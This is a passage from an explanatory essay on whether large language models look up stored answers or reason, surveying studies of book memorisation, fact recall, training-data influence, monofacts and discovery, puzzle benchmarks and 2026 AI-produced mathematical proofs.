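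These differences could make large models better or worse at reasoning than the small-model results suggest. In the grokking experiments, networks needed many passes through the same data to reach a general solution, whereas a large model sees most of its training text only once or a few times. It may never reach a general solution on a rare topic, but it also has less opportunity to memorise. When a model writes out its reasoning, the number of layers no longer limits how many lookups it can chain together. The exact thresholds from small models are therefore a poor guide to large ones. The mechanisms may still carry over, since Pythia, like the small models, learned a common association before a less common one.

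Researchers seldom have a large model's full training data, and for commercial models they usually lack the weights too. They rely on less direct evidence, such as the text a model can recite, the questions it gets wrong and the training documents that affect its answers.

### Whole books in the weights

Some models can reproduce entire books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a file-shared collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They took 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every ten characters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

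They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. Reaching that cut-off takes an average probability of about 87% per token, so it is stricter than it sounds. As a check, they tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one book, no passage reached even a trillionth of the cut-off, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

All three models below had trained on both books, but the results differed greatly between the books and between the models. Each figure is the share of a book that lies in passages above a stated probability.

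| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time. They had to insert a chapter heading whenever the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Ma, Domingo and colleagues similarly reconstructed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens in *Memorization* (2025).

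Tests that count only exact matches miss some of what models have memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which a model had no chance of producing the exact passage but an 86% chance of producing it with a few small changes.

Exact lookup describes these cases well, but they are exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and less than 2% of most of the 200 books. Ma and colleagues found that more popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of their text. This fits the results on associative memories, which fill their capacity with common facts first, rather than keeping every record as a database does.

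Prompt length also matters. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. So the weights contained much of the book, even though the shorter prompts failed to extract most of it.

### Recall that improves with computation

The same gap between storing and finding appears with individual facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and the Technion, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage before it in the article, and as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it. Two questions followed the order of the original text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played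 its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models could think first, by generating intermediate text before answering, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Most of the difficulty lay with rare facts, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro show:

| Source of the facts | Encoded | Encoded facts recalled without thinking | Encoded facts recalled with thinking |
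|---|---|---|---|
| Least visited fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| Most visited fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |

Making a model larger mainly helped it store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. A growing share of the remaining errors came from facts that the model had encoded but could not recall.

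The definitions probably exaggerate the gap between the facts a model encodes and the facts it knows. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it must pass all four to count as knowing the fact. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each of the four would know only 81% of the facts. This difference in strictness cannot explain why thinking helps, because the same four tests apply with and without thinking.

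Calderon and colleagues think it unlikely that thinking helps mainly by letting a model work out facts it had never stored. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded. Each question also needed just one fact.

Running the same database query for longer does not find a missing record, although a better query might. A model that writes before it answers is changing its own query. For the Boardwalk question, it might write that the club was in Manchester, and those words could bring the prompt closer to the text from which it learned about Oasis. Calderon and colleagues cite concurrent work by Gekhman and colleagues that points to a similar effect, in which related facts help the model recall the right one, and to a separate benefit from the extra computation. The database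 comparison fits both effects only if the search is a learned process that may take many steps and still fail.

The way a fact is stored still matters when a question reverses it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when questions followed the original order and 74% when they reversed it. Thinking cut this gap from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder when models could choose from a list of answers, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions and that the failures are in recall.

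Another explanation is that the model stores the fact in only one direction, from Oasis to the Boardwalk. If Oasis is on the list of choices, the model can recall the Boardwalk from it and see that the two match. By thinking before it answers, the model could do the same without a list, naming likely bands and checking each one. The multiple-choice results fit both explanations.

### Which training documents an answer depends on

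If large models look up facts but calculate other answers, the two kinds of answer should depend on training data in different ways. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points.

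The direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it and train the model again. That is far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with influence functions:

$$I(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta).$$

Here θ is the set of trained weights, L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of the model's answer. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. The score is high if giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more probable. Ruis and colleagues calculated the score for 5 million documents, a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens from the training data.

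Like the kernel in Domingos's theorem, this measure of influence compares how a training example and a new answer would each change the weights. Even a model that calculated every answer would have influential documents, so finding them is not evidence of retrieval. The useful evidence for telling retrieval from calculation is how influence differs between questions.

For factual questions, a document that influenced one answer usually did not influence the others. For mathematical questions of the same type, the influence scores were correlated, so a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with another. Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

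The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers and found them for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For mathematical questions, they found two answers for the smaller model and none for the larger one. Many of the influential documents instead showed how to solve the problem. Documents that explained or programmed the slope formula appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

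For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found steps from the answers in sampled documents that did not rank among the most influential, so a lack of answers in the sample is unlikely to fully explain the result. The correlations mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no calculation, which suggests that similar wording does not fully explain them either. The researchers do attribute some of the effect to the format of the worked steps.

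A more serious limitation is the sample size. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, in which case the method would have missed the retrieval. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but they do not rule it out. They also ignored the effects of fine-tuning and calculated influence only through the feed-forward layers, treating attention as fixed. Since they chose mathematical tasks that the models already did well, the results may not extend to harder problems.

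Later work instead chose the training data and examined what transformers learned from it. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained transformers on sequences generated by explicit algorithms. Different kinds of procedural data improved different abilities in later algorithmic tasks, and the study located some of the useful structures inside the networks. This is more direct evidence that training on procedures can leave reusable parts, but it also comes from controlled data.

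### Facts seen once and new discoveries

Whether a model memorises or generalises may also depend on how often it sees each fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls monofacts, facts that occur exactly once in the training data. Statisticians use such items to estimate how much is still unseen. If 2,000 of 10,000 documents each contain a fact that appears nowhere else, the next document has roughly a 20% chance of containing a new fact.

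Kalai and Vempala had used this estimate to explain hallucination, meaning false statements that a model produces as if they were true. If a model's probabilities match its data, it must give some probability to statements it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala assumed that almost all of those were false. Uzunoglu and colleagues added a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible, each with a probability between α and β of being true. If μ is the share of monofacts, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, then for a well-calibrated model and a large training set

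$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,\mu\ \le\ \text{probability of a new true statement}\ \le\ \beta\mu.$$

With μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, between 1% and 10% of the model's statements would be discoveries. On the frontier, it would make between one and nine errors for each discovery.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two openly available models to propose chemical formulas. The training data came from a November 2024 version of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version. A monofact here was a set of chemical elements that occurred in only one training example. With the number of training examples fixed, the models found more of the new formulas as the share of monofacts rose from 0 to 100%. Discoveries also increased with the share of monofacts in a second task, predicting changes to DNA sequences. In a separate test on unseen formulas from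 the 2024 database, hallucinations increased along with discoveries.

More thinking raised the number of discoveries but did not remove the effect of monofacts. Repeating the second-stage training data did weaken it. With three or five passes instead of one, the number of discoveries no longer rose with the share of monofacts. The extra passes helped when there were few monofacts and hurt when there were many.

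Data with more monofacts might lead to more discoveries simply because they are more varied. To check, Uzunoglu and colleagues used 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements and changed only how the examples were distributed among the sets. Discoveries still increased with more monofacts. But adding monofacts also concentrated the remaining examples in fewer sets. With no monofacts, every set had two examples, while with 40% monofacts, the remaining 1,000 sets had six each. The improvement could come partly from the sets with six examples.

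Exact lookup cannot produce a formula that was missing from the training data, but interpolation might. The prompt already named the elements, the required properties and some features of the crystal structure, so the model could have found the right proportions by analogy with similar compounds.

### Puzzles that reasoning models failed

For a few months in 2025, the best-known evidence against reasoning in large models came from puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested models trained to write long chains of reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers could make it harder by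 adding disks, without changing the rules.

On easy puzzles, models that answered without written reasoning did as well as models that used it, or better. Written reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds of model failed almost every time. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

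The view that models retrieve answers fits one comparison especially well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments often measured something other than reasoning. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the study counted those cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models wrote that they were stopping early to avoid a very long list of moves. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one.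 Lawsen acknowledged that this test had too few trials for firm conclusions.

The criticism is valid for the impossible puzzles, but it does not explain the failure on the three-pair puzzle, which has a solution. Output limits cannot be the whole explanation either. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens a move, eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. Small errors could account for much of the failure, since a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time would complete all 2,550 correctly only 8% of the time. Such a model might have the right method but carry it out unreliably.

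Asking a model for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi does not show whether it reasons or retrieves, because many programming textbooks contain the solution and the model could have retrieved it. The experiments also tested models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about what later models can do.

### What proofs of open problems can show

When a model solves an open problem, the answer cannot have been in its training data, as it might have been for a textbook exercise. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

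Larger results followed. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that on 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, beating a standard approximation method even slightly is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. The proof came with a version in the Lean language that a computer can check. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

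These results rule out exact lookup as a general account of what large models do. They are also hard to explain as interpolation with a fixed measure of similarity, because a blend of two correct proofs is not usually a proof. The models also did more than repeat expert opinion. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2.

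By the operational definition, the systems that produced these proofs reason about mathematics. It is harder to tell whether they recombined stored programs or had learned a general procedure for finding proofs. A formal proof is a series of steps, each following one of a small number of rules. A system that stored only those rules, and could chain them without limit, could in principle prove any theorem, so this kind of recombination is itself a general procedure. The two explanations differ only if we specify how many stored programs a model can combine, and in what ways.

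The content of the proofs is ambiguous too. The unit distance result was innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field, which could be called either recombination or insight. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, in messages that Aaronson published on *Shtetl-Optimized*, wrote that the Unique Games proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike the two codes she compared it with. A code here represents information with redundancy so that a test can detect errors. A construction like that is hard to describe as selecting a stored item. But the proof also relied heavily on earlier work, and when OpenAI released it, hardly anyone understood it well enough to say which parts were new.

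Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists working on the same problem rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. The model therefore had many recent ideas from an active field to draw on.

A finished proof also does not show how the system found it. If a model makes many attempts and a checker rejects the wrong ones, the search may have contributed as much to the proof as what the model learned in training. Even in the chemistry experiments, making 16 attempts at each problem instead of one produced far more discoveries. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what was in the training data, change the problems systematically and record failures as well as successes, as they can with small models.

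### Where the picture's defenders and critics stand

Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, repeats the 2023 analogy in stronger terms. Its chapter *Future of AI*, online in late 2025, describes a trained model as a static database that is good only for retrieving information. According to Chollet, models given examples in a prompt retrieve and reapply functions memorised in training rather than really learning new skills. They are therefore "helpless" on any problem with no direct equivalent in the training data, however simple. The chapter adds that larger models will have the same weakness because it comes from fitting curves to data.

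The chapter's examples show why this view is plausible. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users asked it which was heavier, ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers. It answered that they weighed the same, because a trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the web. The common association overrode the details of the prompt, as in the experiments where "the" displaced the right answer.

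In remarks quoted in the post *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet had earlier said that language models cannot adapt to novelty unless someone adds a further step, such as running them inside a search loop. Systems that write long chains of reasoning and test many attempts may fall under this exception. If they do, the 2026 proofs do not contradict Chollet's claim about a model on its own, but the claim then has little bearing on how people use the strongest systems.

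The blog post *Reasoning Models are Stored Program Computers* argues that the analogy between a model's weights and a fixed stock of programs missed something that was not obvious in 2023. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it can write new instructions and then run them. A model that writes a plan and follows it does something similar. The programs in its weights would then be only a starting point, because the text it writes can specify procedures that training never supplied.

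Shalizi's version of this view is more flexible than Chollet's because it includes synthesis as well as retrieval. Mathematics has its own traditions of proof, so a new theorem could count as a synthesis of them. But if "synthesis" covers even a construction that specialists find alien, it also covers most of what others would call reasoning.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) objects to a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics treat each new achievement as unremarkable and then name another that would change their minds. John Pavlus is more cautious in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He considers the Apple study alongside gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and concludes that the science of AI reasoning is far from settled.

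Chollet's chapter makes one checkable claim, that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of additions will keep making mistakes because it interpolates between examples and does not learn the exact method. Dong and colleagues' small transformer is a counterexample, since it made no mistakes when tested on unseen ten-digit additions.
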